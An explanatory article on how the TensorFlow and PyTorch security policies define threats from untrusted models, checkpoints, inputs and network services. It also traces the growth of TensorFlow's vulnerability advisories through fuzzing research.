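# Threat-model statements in the security policies of TensorFlow and PyTorch

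## What a machine learning framework runs, and how its flaws are reported

TensorFlow, developed by Google, and PyTorch, which began at Meta, are open-source frameworks, meaning software libraries for building, training and running machine learning models. Much other software is built on them. Both projects publish security policies based on the claim that a model is a program, so anyone who runs a stranger's model is running that stranger's code at their own risk. The policies give the same warning to anyone who opens the frameworks' network services to strangers.

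The claim determines the answers to many practical questions, such as whether a crash counts as a security vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and whether users get an alert about it. How accurately the claim describes the software depends on what a computer does when it loads a model.

### Loading and running a model

A trained model has two parts. One is a description of a calculation, such as multiplying the input by a table of numbers, adding a column of numbers, setting negative results to zero, and so on through many layers. The other is the numbers themselves, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted in small steps to make the model's answers more accurate. A file that holds these numbers is called a checkpoint.

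In PyTorch the description is usually ordinary Python code, which the Python interpreter runs line by line. TensorFlow can also run each step as soon as the Python code calls for it (eager mode), but production systems more often use graph mode. In graph mode, TensorFlow first gathers the steps into a computation graph, a list of the steps and the connections between them, and then runs the graph. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI, explains that graph mode is attractive because TensorFlow can optimise a finished graph for speed and a saved graph runs without Python.

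Python code and graphs both run as operations, or ops, which are single computing steps that the framework offers, such as a matrix multiplication. Users call ops from Python, but the work usually happens in C++, a language that compiles to fast machine code. Debian counts about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 of C++ in its package of PyTorch 2.6.0. GitLab's *PyTorch* advisory listing includes a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker crash a program, in `ctc_loss`. Users call this function from Python, but the fault is in a C++ file, `LossCTC.cpp`.

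Python raises an error when code tries to access an element past the end of a list. C++ generally does not, unless the programmer wrote a check. So when an op receives an array whose shape its author did not anticipate, such as an empty one, it may read or write memory that does not belong to it, which is called memory corruption. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who controls the stray bytes can sometimes make it run their own code. TensorFlow's developers guard many ops with an assertion called CHECK, which kills the whole process when a condition is false. A CHECK failure is much better than memory corruption, but on a shared server it interrupts service for every user.

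Researchers find many of these faults by fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Ops suit this method because a framework has hundreds of them and a machine can try unusual arguments automatically. A crash found this way may not matter for security, because the fuzzer calls the op directly, with arguments that a sensible model might never contain.

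Loading a model file can be dangerous even before the model runs, and the degree of danger depends on the file's format. PyTorch files commonly use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can include running code. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), a set of recommendations for model publishers, lists both pickle and TensorFlow's SavedModel as formats that can include arbitrary code. Safetensors, by contrast, holds only weights, and GGUF holds weights and some metadata.

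HiddenLayer's findings on SavedModel are a little narrower than Google's grouping suggests. Its researchers could not get arbitrary Python code into a saved graph, but they did not need to, because a graph can contain ordinary TensorFlow ops that read files, write files and list directories. *My model is malware to you* (2025), a conference paper on the hidden capabilities of TensorFlow's functions, also treats the framework's own features as the attacker's tools. A hostile TensorFlow model may therefore do harm without exploiting a bug.

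### Four things an attacker might control

An attacker can supply the model, the checkpoint, the input, or a network connection to one of the framework's own services. These four positions differ in how much power they give and in how much the user has done to let the attacker in. ("Untrusted", in this field, describes anything that comes from someone who may be an attacker.)

An attacker has the most power when he controls the model. He chooses which ops run and with which arguments, so he can use a file-writing op as intended or corrupt memory by passing a malformed array to a buggy op. Much of the later argument is about whether the memory bug gives him anything more. It seems to add little if he can already overwrite the user's files through a legitimate op, which is easier. But some services might accept strangers' models and allow only a vetted list of harmless ops, and there a memory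 bug in an allowed op would let him get past the restriction. The bug also matters if a model written without hostile intent happens to use the faulty op on data from outside.

In a checkpoint attack, the user runs their own model code but loads weights from someone else. If the weights are in a pickle file, this can be as dangerous as loading the whole model from that source, because code may run during loading. If the checkpoint contains only data, the danger depends on how the program uses it. TensorFlow's maintainers give the example of a model that stores text in a variable and uses it to build a file path. An attacker who altered the checkpoint could make the model read or write a different file.

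The input is the photograph, sound clip or sentence that the model processes. The user may have written the model and trained the weights himself, and the attacker may be a visitor who uploads a picture to a website. A decoder has to unpack the file before the model can process the picture, and decoders have often had memory bugs. TensorFlow's maintainers describe some file formats as safe and advise isolation for the others, giving a malicious video as an example of the risk.

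Large training jobs run on many machines at once, which exchange work over a network. TensorFlow has a server for this purpose, and PyTorch has a package called `torch.distributed`. Both projects say in nearly the same terms that these services are for internal use, send messages unencrypted, have no authorisation step, and execute whatever work arrives. Anyone who can reach such a service can run code with the privileges of the person who started it.

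The attacker positions overlap. Someone who can reach a TensorFlow server can send it a graph, and so has the same power as a model's author. Only an attacker limited to supplying input reliably needs a bug to gain that power.

The usual precaution for the other three is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine that limits what a running program can reach. Both projects recommend one for untrusted models. Some risk remains, because, as HiddenLayer's researchers point out, the sandbox may itself contain something worth stealing or corrupting, such as the training data.

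### What a threat model is for

Most open-source projects put their security instructions in a text file named SECURITY.md. GitHub hosts the code of both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and its documentation page *Adding a security policy to your repository* suggests that the file list the supported versions and explain how to report a vulnerability. GitHub links to the file when someone opens a new issue. A file with only this information tells a researcher where to report a flaw, but not whether the maintainers will consider it a vulnerability.

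A threat model is a statement of which attackers and which uses a piece of software is meant to withstand. Maintainers can use it to sort reported flaws into those in scope, which they accept as security vulnerabilities, and those out of scope, which they may still fix but treat as ordinary bugs.

A machine learning framework is comparable to the Python interpreter. If a script deletes every file in a folder, nobody calls this a vulnerability in Python, because running scripts is the interpreter's job. But if a legitimate script passes a stranger's data to one of Python's built-in functions and the function corrupts memory, the fault plausibly lies with Python rather than the script's author. Python's short *Security Policy* file directs reporters to a fuller policy and threat model in the project's developer guide. That longer text, also titled *Security policy*, states that "Not all bugs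 are vulnerabilities" and requires reporters to check a finding against the threat model before they send it. The flaw must also be exploitable from code or deployments that might exist in the real world, which rules out some artificial test cases.

*Python Security*, a collection of notes on the language, advises people who want to run untrusted scripts to put the interpreter inside a sandbox rather than try to build a sandbox inside the interpreter. The frameworks' advice on untrusted models follows the same reasoning.

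The comparison fits models closely and inputs nearly as well. It fits checkpoints less well, because users who download a file of weights think they are getting data, which is true of some formats.

### From private report to public record

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the maintainers in private, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. PyTorch takes these reports through a form on GitHub, and TensorFlow takes them through Google's Bug Hunters site. The maintainers reproduce the problem and decide whether it is in scope. If they accept it, they write an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability. TensorFlow labels each of its advisories with TFSA, the year and a number. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, maintainers usually draft the advisory where only the people involved can see it, fix the flaw in a temporary private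 copy of the code, and publish the advisory once a patched release is out. TensorFlow's maintainers generally batch their fixes into a quarterly release.

After maintainers publish an advisory, GitHub reviews it, adds it to a database, and may send automatic alerts to projects that depend on the affected version. A bug that the maintainers have ruled out of scope usually leads to none of these steps, even if they fix it the same week.

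The advisory often carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which is a public identifier for one vulnerability. Other databases add their own identifiers. *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, concerns a PyTorch flaw that release 2.6.0 fixed, and lists the same flaw as CVE-2025-32434 and GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6. A count of identifiers would therefore include this flaw several times.

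A record usually also has a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical. CVSS calculates the score from a string of codes called a vector, in which each code describes one property of the flaw. The vector in OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) has eight codes. The attack can come over a network (AV:N) and needs no unusual conditions (AC:L) or account on the victim's system (PR:N), but a user has to do something first, in this case load a file (UI:R). The damage stays within the authority of the vulnerable component (S:U), and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. The version 3.1 formula turns the first four codes into an exploitability value of 2.84 and the last three into an impact value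 of 5.87. Their sum is 8.71, which the formula rounds up to 8.8, or High. If the attack needed no user action, the score would be 9.8, or Critical.

That vector doesn't record whether the project had told its users never to load such a file. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The database's staff assume the worst where a record lacks detail, so a vulnerability with no published details gets a 10.0. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, aimed to analyse every CVE until April 2026, when it gave up that goal because of the growing volume. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST no longer routinely adds its own score where the body that assigned the CVE has supplied one.

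Who assigns the CVE number therefore matters more than it used to. The CVE Program authorises organisations as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each of which assigns numbers within a stated scope. GitHub's *Why you shouldn’t fear requesting a CVE for your open source project* (2022) gives Google, Microsoft and Apple as examples of companies that assign CVEs for their own products. GitHub is also a CNA, and assigns numbers when a project's maintainers request them, unless another CNA covers the project.

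Maintainers do not have a veto, however. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's own supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign a number. MITRE, a non-profit that is also the program's secretariat, runs one of the "CNAs of last resort" that take such cases. If the flaw is not yet public, a researcher whose report the CNA has rejected must go through a dispute procedure instead. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign the number.

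The rules also affect how much a written threat model can achieve. The program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A threat model in SECURITY.md is clearly an explicit policy, but "implicit" leaves room for what users expect without having read anything. Documentation also matters when a CNA assesses a default setting. The CNA may decline to treat the setting as a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known, but should treat it as one if its effects would surprise people.

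Keras, a programming interface that runs on top of TensorFlow, lets developers store arbitrary Python code inside a model. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), Google considered this sufficiently covered by TensorFlow's security policy and therefore not a vulnerability. The center, which handles vulnerability reports across many suppliers, replied that many newcomers trust a well-known library to run only its own code when it loads a model, and that this expectation amounts to an implicit policy. It published the flaw as CVE-2024-3660, hoping to get users to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later, where a safe loading mode is the default. The notice still lists Google's status for that CVE as "Not Affected".

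## TensorFlow's first security policy

### Flaws in the underlying libraries

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) looked for conventional software bugs at a time when much of the research on attacking machine learning concerned inputs that fool a model, such as a picture altered to make a classifier mislabel it. The paper examined TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe and Torch (a predecessor of PyTorch), and listed 15 flaws with CVE numbers.

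All 15 were in libraries that the frameworks or their sample applications relied on. Eleven were in OpenCV, which Caffe and Torch used to read images, and two were in other image libraries that Caffe used. The two that affected TensorFlow were in numpy, a widely used Python library for numerical arrays, and `wave.py`, a module that reads sound files. TensorFlow had about 887,000 lines of its own code and used 97 Python modules, so even a short model depended on a lot of code that its developer had never looked at.

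Xiao and colleagues turned some of the flaws into working attacks. One numpy function went into an endless loop when it received an empty array, and crafted sound files that triggered the bug made a sample TensorFlow application hang. The more serious attack, on Caffe, used a flaw in OpenCV's reader for BMP pictures. The reader copied data into a fixed-size buffer but took the amount to copy from the picture file, so a hostile file could make it write past the end. The researchers used such a file to get a remote shell through one of Caffe's sample programs, which gave them control of the machine. They also argued that an attacker could change a classifier's answer by overwriting the result in memory, but did not report doing so.

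These attacks all came through the input. The researchers left out threats from training data and models for lack of space, but remarked that an attacker who supplies a model can do harm without exploiting any vulnerability. TensorFlow's maintainers later made a similar point in their policy.

They found the flaws mainly by fuzzing, and noticed that a common kind of fuzzing works poorly on image classifiers. Many fuzzers look for inputs that make a program take a new path through its code, but nearly every picture takes the same path through a classifier. Fuzzing the ops directly avoids this problem.

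### The first advisories

In December 2017, the news site TechNode reported that Blade, a security team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, had found a serious flaw while reviewing TensorFlow's code and had told Google about it (TechNode, 2017). Yang Yong, the head of the team, said that if a robot's designers had used the vulnerable component, a hacker could probably take control of the robot. In *Tencent Finds Vulnerabilities in Google’s AI System*, Mo (2017) quoted an employee in Google's Beijing office, who asked not to be named. The employee said that because TensorFlow was an open-source platform, users could be vulnerable to third-party software that they had not tested before use. This reply places the risk on the person who runs third-party software, as the written policy also does.

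TensorFlow's advisory index credits Blade with all six numbered advisories for 2018 and with an unnumbered one for an out-of-bounds read in versions up to 1.4. The unnumbered one may be the flaw that Tencent announced in December, though neither news report has enough technical detail to confirm this.

The six flaws were mostly in code that reads files. Two were in the BMP and GIF image decoders, which an attacker could reach by supplying an input. Three were in code that reads a checkpoint's meta file, a configuration file, and a model for TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. The sixth came from an old copy of Snappy, a compression library.

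CVE records for at least two of these flaws appeared only in April 2019, and the severity scores are hard to reconcile. GitLab's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) describes the checkpoint flaw as an out-of-bounds read that a malicious file could cause. The security company Tenable's *CVE-2018-7575* (2019) scores the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, with a vector that assumes the victim need not do anything and the attacker can seriously damage the system's integrity. But somebody has to load the checkpoint, and an out-of-bounds read does not alter memory.

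The TensorFlow Lite flaw was in TOCO, a tool that converts models. According to the advisory collection Ecosyste.ms, a malicious model could crash TOCO or possibly make it run the attacker's code. It scored 8.8 because its vector includes an action by the user. OSV's record of the flaw, *CVE-2018-8825* (2019), has a publication date of 23 April 2019, more than three months after the end of the year in TensorFlow's own advisory number.

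The project published only two advisories in 2019. One was for another fault in GIF decoding, which Baidu reported, and the other was for a heap buffer overflow that TensorFlow's developers found. TensorFlow's index had only nine numbered entries in early 2020. By the end of the year it had 42, of which 34 were from 2020.

Most of the increase came from AIVul, a team at Qihoo 360, the security company where two of the 2017 paper's authors worked. Of the 34 advisories, 27 credit AIVul's reports or "variant analysis" based on them, which means searching the code for other instances of a known mistake. The other seven came from four internal discoveries, two bugs that users had reported publicly on GitHub, and one report from a security lab at Alipay, the Chinese payments company.

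The flaws were also of a different kind. Eight were in TensorFlow Lite, and many of the rest were in individual ops that did not check their arguments. For example, three advisories concern invalid lists of the points at which one op, `RaggedCountSparseOutput`, should split its data. Depending on the values in the list, the result was a heap buffer overflow, a segmentation fault (a crash in which the operating system stops a program for accessing the wrong memory) or an abort. One advisory covers a flaw that the index lists only for release candidates (trial versions) of version 2.4.0.

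### The text of the policy

The index urges users to read TensorFlow's security model in the project's SECURITY.md file, titled *Using TensorFlow Securely*. The date of the first version is uncertain. A copy from 26 November 2019 has the full text, including a public key for encrypting sensitive reports. The key was created on 26 January 2018, according to its opening bytes, so the version with that key dates from between then and November 2019. The passages about models may be older than the key. The key dates from about five weeks after the press reported Blade's discovery, so Blade's reports may have prompted the maintainers to set up a formal channel, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

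The policy starts from the claim that models are programs. A running graph may read and write files, use the network and start other processes, with all the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The maintainers defend this flexibility as part of the platform's power and state that TensorFlow is not a sandbox.

The maintainers then go through the ways a stranger might supply a model. Someone who provides kernels, the compiled code that carries out ops, can run code on the user's machine, and so can someone who provides the Python code that builds a graph. Even with a saved graph that has no accompanying code, users should assume that the process "effectively executes arbitrary code", because the ops available to a graph are so powerful. The maintainers therefore advise users always to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and suggest nsjail, a Google tool that isolates Linux processes.

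Some services try to avoid the problem by allowing only a few safe ops. The maintainers call this a common solution that is possible in theory, but still recommend a sandbox. Later research supports their caution about filtering models. *My model is malware to you* tested attacks that use TensorFlow's ordinary functions, and the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub and the scanning tool ModelScan detected none of them.

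The policy treats checkpoints more carefully, because whether a stranger's checkpoint is safe depends on the graph that uses it. The maintainers give the example of a graph with `tf.cond`, an op that runs one of two branches depending on a condition. Suppose one branch is harmless, the other is unsafe, and the condition depends on a variable. TensorFlow stores variables in the checkpoint, so whoever supplies the checkpoint chooses the branch, even if the user wrote the whole graph.

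This could matter, for example, in a contest where entrants train the same model and submit their weights for comparison. The policy requires the organisers of such a service to audit the model carefully, and recommends that they also run it in a sandbox. An audit is harder than a test run, because the graph may never enter the unsafe branch when run with the organisers' own weights.

The maintainers accept that a model can process untrusted data safely if the software has no bugs. They advise against relying on this because it is easy to write a model that untrusted data can subvert, and any complex system has bugs. They compare a graph to a Python program, which a bug in the interpreter or a library can make unsafe even if its author checks all untrusted input. In a later copy of the policy, which TensorFlow used for its separate collection of example models, the link illustrating a library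 bug leads to CVE-2017-12852, the numpy flaw that Xiao and colleagues had used to hang a TensorFlow application.

The last of these warnings concerns two servers with similar names. `tf.train.Server`, the unauthenticated server for distributed training, runs any graph it receives, so the maintainers tell users to isolate the network it runs on. `ModelServer`, part of a separate project called TensorFlow Serving, answers requests using models its owner has already installed. It also has no authentication by default, but a stranger who connects can only send inputs to the installed graphs. The policy therefore allows owners to expose `ModelServer` to an untrusted network if they have carefully audited the graphs. The maintainers still recommend running it under an account with few permissions, authenticating requests, and sandboxing it.

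### What counted as a vulnerability

If a model may do anything, it isn't obvious what could count as a security flaw in the framework that runs it. The maintainers' answer was to look at the individual op. A graph that writes files, uses the network, runs forever or exhausts the machine's memory is a vulnerability only if this behaviour is "outside the specifications of the operations involved". They give three examples:

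- A `FileWriter` that writes a file is doing its job, so this is not a vulnerability.
- A `MatMul`, which multiplies matrices, has no business running binary code. If an attacker can make it do so, that is a vulnerability.
- A `tf.tile` op, which repeats an array, may ask for more memory than the machine has. TensorFlow should then exit cleanly, with an exception in Python or an error status in C++. If it does, TensorFlow has behaved correctly, and any service that falls over because it did not expect the error has a vulnerability of its own.

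The policy also treats any bug that makes TensorFlow access memory it does not own, or "terminate in an unclean way", as a vulnerability. A CHECK failure counts as unclean termination, so a `tf.tile` op that hit a CHECK on an oversized request would merit an advisory, while one that raised an exception would not.

The policy treats a crash that only a hostile graph could cause as a vulnerability, which fits awkwardly with the maintainers' statement that anyone who supplies a graph can effectively run arbitrary code. Under the policy, a hostile model that crashes its own process by passing bad arguments to `RaggedCountSparseOutput` exploits a vulnerability in TensorFlow, but one that overwrites the user's files with a legitimate op does not.

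The trouble arose because the definition refers only to what the op does, not to who could make it do so. The maintainers did ask reporters for an attack scenario explaining who could exploit the flaw and what they would gain. For many crashes, the attacker would already have to control the model and would gain nothing new. But the scenario was meant to help the maintainers evaluate reports quickly, and no rule excluded a flaw that lacked a convincing one, so someone who had fuzzed an op until it crashed could point to the crash itself as proof.

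There are decent arguments for the broad definition, however. A framework's developers don't know which models people will write, so they can't easily tell which ops will handle untrusted data. One 2020 advisory concerns a CHECK failure in an LSTM, a type of network often used for text, when it receives a zero-length input. Going by that description, an ordinary model might fail because a visitor sent it an empty message. Requiring reporters to produce a benign model would have made more work for them, and might have excluded bugs like this one when they failed to think of the right model.

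The definition also covered memory bugs in harmless ops, which protected services that allow only those ops. This argument is weaker, because the maintainers had already told such services to use a sandbox. Conversion tools like TOCO are a better case, because someone who only wants to convert a stranger's model may not expect any of it to run.

A severity score can make a flaw look worse than it is when the attacker's position is unclear. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch lists a September 2020 flaw in `StringNGrams`, an op that splits text into short sequences. The op did not check its `data_splits` argument, so "a user" could pass values that overflowed a buffer and leaked the contents of memory. The flaw scored 9.8, or Critical. `data_splits` tells the op where to divide the data, and a model would normally compute it rather than take it from a website visitor, so the person who can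 choose it freely is the one who writes the graph. The score seems fair if "a user" means a visitor whose text reaches that argument.

### How the maintainers promised to handle reports

The 2019 version promised that a small security team would acknowledge an emailed report within one business day and send a more detailed response within seven days. The team would then confirm the flaw, judge its severity, warn any third-party projects that needed to act before publication, and prepare an advisory. Wherever possible, it would fix the current development code and the last minor release of each of the two latest major versions. It would publish patch releases along with the advisory and credit the reporter, or keep the name confidential on request.

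The copy for the example models has the same reply times but a larger promise about fixes. Wherever possible, the team would now repair every release up to one year old. Each version would have support for only one year, and the maintainers noted that they issued patch releases mostly for security reasons. (They had copied the text into that project with small changes, whereas TensorFlow's replacement policy covers all of the organisation's repositories in a single document.)

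The maintainers appear to have been working this way by September 2020. According to stack.watch, they fixed the `StringNGrams` flaw in all five release lines from 1.15 to 2.3. Under the 2019 rule they would have had to patch only the first and last. Half of the 34 advisories from 2020 list all versions from 1.15.0 to 2.3.0 as affected, so the team might have to adapt a single fix five times. The broad definition of a vulnerability therefore created more work, because a crash that only a hostile model could cause had to get the same treatment as a flaw in an image decoder.

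The last version of the old policy, which survives in a copy in Android's source code, gives no reply times. TensorFlow's maintainers promise only to take in reports as soon as they can, "given the size of the team and the number of reports". They acknowledge high-impact flaws and patch them faster, and hold fixes for other flaws for a quarterly release. The policy still includes the one-year promise and the definition of a vulnerability, whose only change since 2019 was a correction to the capitalisation of "TensorFlow".

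## The TensorFlow advisories of 2021 and 2022

TensorFlow's advisory index grew from 42 numbered entries at the end of 2020 to 412 at the end of 2022. The 2021 advisories run up to TFSA-2021-200 and the 2022 advisories up to TFSA-2022-170. Most of the new entries concern ops that crashed or accessed memory out of bounds when given unexpected arguments. The policy at the time counted such a crash as a vulnerability even if only the model's author could cause it.

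### Two counts of the surge

The advisories came in batches that followed TensorFlow's releases. The first 108 of 2021 concern versions before 2.5, nearly all of the next 58 concern versions before 2.6, and the last 34 concern versions before 2.7. The first batch was three times as large as the total for 2020.

The tracker stack.watch counts CVE records instead of advisories, and its totals are close to TensorFlow's own.

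| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories in TensorFlow's index | 34 | 200 | 170 |
| CVE records on stack.watch | 35 | 201 | 164 |

Part of the difference arises because the tracker lists each CVE under the year it was published, regardless of the year in its number. CVE-2023-33976, for example, was published in July 2024 and is the tracker's only record for 2024. The effect was larger in 2019, when the tracker shows seven records and TensorFlow published two advisories, because some of the 2018 flaws got their CVE records late.

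Both lists also contain apparent duplicates. CVE-2022-41902 and CVE-2022-41910 have identical descriptions and the same fix. In TensorFlow's index, TFSA-2022-086 and TFSA-2022-169 share the title "CHECK failure in SobolSample via missing validation", and two more entries from 2022 describe a denial of service through `Conv3DBackpropFilterV2`, one from Brown University and one from a GitHub user. Perhaps the first fix was incomplete, or two people found the same crash. If one CVE covers both entries in a pair, the index will have more entries than there are CVEs.

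Finally, the product is loosely defined in the tracker. Its TensorFlow page includes a flaw in TensorFlow Serving and another in a Java library that loads TensorFlow models, with a warning that some flaws may be listed under other product names. None of this changes the size of the increase, which was about sixfold between 2020 and 2021 by either count.

### The flaws and who found them

The table below roughly classifies the 370 advisory titles from the two years, most of which name the kind of fault. "Null pointer" covers attempts to use an address that refers to nothing, which normally crashes the program. "Division by zero" includes titles that mention a floating point exception, the error that usually results. Four titles from 2021 name two kinds of fault and count under both.

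| Fault named in the title | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an array's bounds | 53 | 23 |
| Division by zero | 46 | 7 |
| Null pointer | 34 | 8 |
| CHECK failure | 17 | 58 |
| None of these | 54 | 74 |

The 2022 count of CHECK failures is a minimum. Nine titles from that year contain only the general description "missing validation causes denial of service", and at least one of these flaws, in the `DeleteSessionTensor` op, was also a CHECK failure. Another 20 titles mention a segmentation fault but none of the four causes.

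Entries in the index also differ in what counts as one flaw. Divisions by zero in TensorFlow Lite take up 15 entries in the first batch of 2021, most of which cover one op each. TFSA-2021-150, by contrast, covers division by zero in "most convolution operators". A team that reported the same mistake op by op could therefore get many more advisories than one that reported it as a pattern.

The most common fault was out-of-bounds access in 2021 and CHECK failures in 2022. The typical flaw had therefore become less dangerous, but the average severity score on stack.watch rose from 6.62 to 7.17.

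The finders also changed. The index usually lists a person or team for each entry but not always an affiliation, so the figure for Singapore Management University includes entries matched to two of its researchers by name.

| Finder | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360's AIVul team | 92 | 20 |
| Baidu | 86 | 3 |
| TensorFlow's own developers | 10 | 39 |
| Users' reports on GitHub | 10 | 9 |
| Brown University | 0 | 42 |
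| Singapore Management University | 0 | 18 |
| University of Virginia | 1 | 11 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 0 | 10 |
| Others, or several finders | 3 | 20 |

(Two entries in each year credit two of these groups, so the columns add up to 202 and 172.)

Security teams at two Chinese companies found 176 of the 200 flaws from 2021. In 2022, much of the work passed to university researchers, some of whom were building tools they later described in papers. All ten entries from the Beijing Institute of Technology are CHECK failures.

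### Tools for finding crashes

Baidu researchers presented one such tool at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, in November 2021. *AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuzzer that changes whole models instead of calling ops one at a time. The index credits most of Baidu's advisories to two of the contributors, Yakun Zhang and Ying Wang.

AIModel-Mutator loads the graph from a saved model and changes it in ways that keep it valid, because TensorFlow's format check would reject a file damaged by random changes. It can swap one op for another, or alter the tensors (the arrays of numbers that ops take and return) while keeping the data type that each op requires. It favours values that are likely to cause problems, such as empty tensors and dimensions of size zero. It mostly uses tensors with 0, 1, 2 or 4 dimensions, because many ops reject tensors with too many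 dimensions. Some arguments must also be consistent with each other. For example, a sparse tensor stores only its non-zero entries and a list of their positions, and the list must fit the tensor's declared shape.

Feng and colleagues used the tool to generate models for 66 flaws that already had CVE numbers, and found six new flaws in TensorFlow 2.4.3. Six is a small share of Baidu's 86 advisories, so most of those probably came from other methods.

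In the abstract of their talk, Feng and Hu (2021) explained that they tested whole models because fuzzing individual functions misses "deep" flaws, which appear only in a certain context that a fuzzer can hardly construct from nothing. They counted at least four such flaws, two of which appear when a finished model processes input, and wrote that an attacker could easily craft an input to crash the system. Flaws that appear at that stage come closest to the case of an attacker who controls only the input.

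Researchers at Brown University went in the opposite direction, down to the C++ code. Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, built a fuzzer for kernels. Python doesn't fix the types of a function's arguments in advance, but C++ does, so a tool working at this level knows whether a kernel expects a whole number, a list or a tensor. IvySyn works in three steps:

1. It searches the framework's source code for kernels and wraps each one in fuzzing code.
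2. It runs the tests that the framework's developers wrote. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper takes over and calls the kernel repeatedly with altered arguments of the right types.
3. After a crash, it works backwards to the Python function that calls the kernel and writes a short Python program that causes the same crash.

The third step matters because it might be impossible to trigger a kernel crash from Python. It also gives the developers a program that reproduces the problem.

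Christou and colleagues chose the altered arguments by studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow CVEs, along with bug reports for PyTorch. They found that large positive or negative numbers, empty lists and tensors, and tensors with many dimensions had often caused the crashes. The published advisories thus helped researchers find more flaws of the same sort.

IvySyn fuzzed 412 TensorFlow kernels and 747 PyTorch kernels. It found crashes in 103 of the TensorFlow kernels and 81 of the PyTorch kernels, and wrote working Python programs for 86 and 49 of these. The frameworks' developers confirmed and fixed 61 previously unknown flaws, and 39 of them received CVE numbers. All 39 were apparently in TensorFlow, since the index credits Brown with 39 advisories before the last batch of 2022.

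Google was already fuzzing TensorFlow with its own tool, Atheris, which needs a developer to write some code for each function it tests. In five rounds on 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes and Atheris found 47. When given IvySyn's type information, Atheris found 64. In *IvySyn*, a summary for his department's website, Christou (2023) called the number of flaws surprisingly large for frameworks that several parties test so heavily.

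Kang, Rattanukul and colleagues (2022), working in Singapore, built *SkipFuzz* to avoid wasted attempts. Most random arguments repeatedly fail the same validation check, so trying them reveals nothing new. The tool sorts possible arguments into categories by type, shape and value, and records whether a function accepts, rejects or crashes on each category. From these results it infers which arguments the function allows, then picks new arguments to test that inference. The researchers reported 43 crashes, of which developers had confirmed 28 as new and assigned CVE numbers to 13 by the time of the paper.

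SkipFuzz counts any abnormal process termination as a denial-of-service flaw. Kang and colleagues cite TensorFlow's security policy for this, in effect turning the policy's definition into an automatic test. The test can't determine whether an attacker could have caused the termination.

### Why odd arguments crash an op

Some of the Python functions that call ops check their arguments first. But TensorFlow also exposes its ops more directly through a module called `tf.raw_ops`, and calls made that way may reach the kernel with little checking. Christou and colleagues say that frameworks do not necessarily intend model developers to use these direct connections, although anyone can call them.

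The kernel then depends on whatever checks its author wrote. `DeleteSessionTensor`, the op with the failed assertion, reads a single value from an argument called a handle. Its author assumed that the handle would always have the right shape and called a function that aborts the process if it doesn't. The maintainers fixed this by checking the shape first, so TensorFlow now returns an error that the calling program can catch. According to Christou and colleagues, similar assumptions exist throughout TensorFlow's code.

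A missing check can also be more serious. The `EditDistance` op, which measures how many changes turn one sequence into another, uses its arguments to calculate where in memory to write the answer. The code checked whether this location was past the end of the output array but not whether it was before the beginning, so someone who chose the arguments could make the op write outside the array. The maintainers added the missing check and published the flaw as TFSA-2022-077. `EditDistance` had already appeared in the index for a null pointer in 2021, and it appeared again in 2023 for an integer overflow.

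Fuzzers do well here because an op may take several tensors, each with its own type, shape and values, and its developer has to foresee every bad combination. Of the 86 TensorFlow crashes that IvySyn reproduced from Python, 34 came from tensors with random dimension sizes, 25 from tensors full of extreme values, and 18 from putting a test's own valid arguments in the wrong places. Kang and colleagues also tried a version of SkipFuzz that picked arguments at random. Only 1% of its calls ran without an error, but it found 52 crashes, compared with 168 for the full tool.

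TensorFlow's use of assertions added to the number of advisories. Of the same 86 crashes, 56 were deliberate aborts. IvySyn found no aborts in PyTorch, which does not end the process in this way. A mistaken assumption that led to an advisory in TensorFlow might have caused an ordinary Python error in PyTorch, or a segmentation fault if nothing checked the assumption.

### One CHECK failure from report to release

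TFSA-2022-164 is a typical advisory of the period. It credits Hong Jin Kang, SkipFuzz's first author, and concerns `SparseMatrixNNZ`, an op that counts the non-zero entries of a sparse matrix. The op expects an argument of rank 0, meaning that TensorFlow treats the whole packed matrix as one item with no dimensions. An argument of any other rank causes a CHECK failure.

The flaw may well have been found with SkipFuzz, although the advisory doesn't mention the tool. SkipFuzz runs each test in a separate process and records the ones that crash. The researchers then examine the crashes by hand and group those with the same cause before reporting them.

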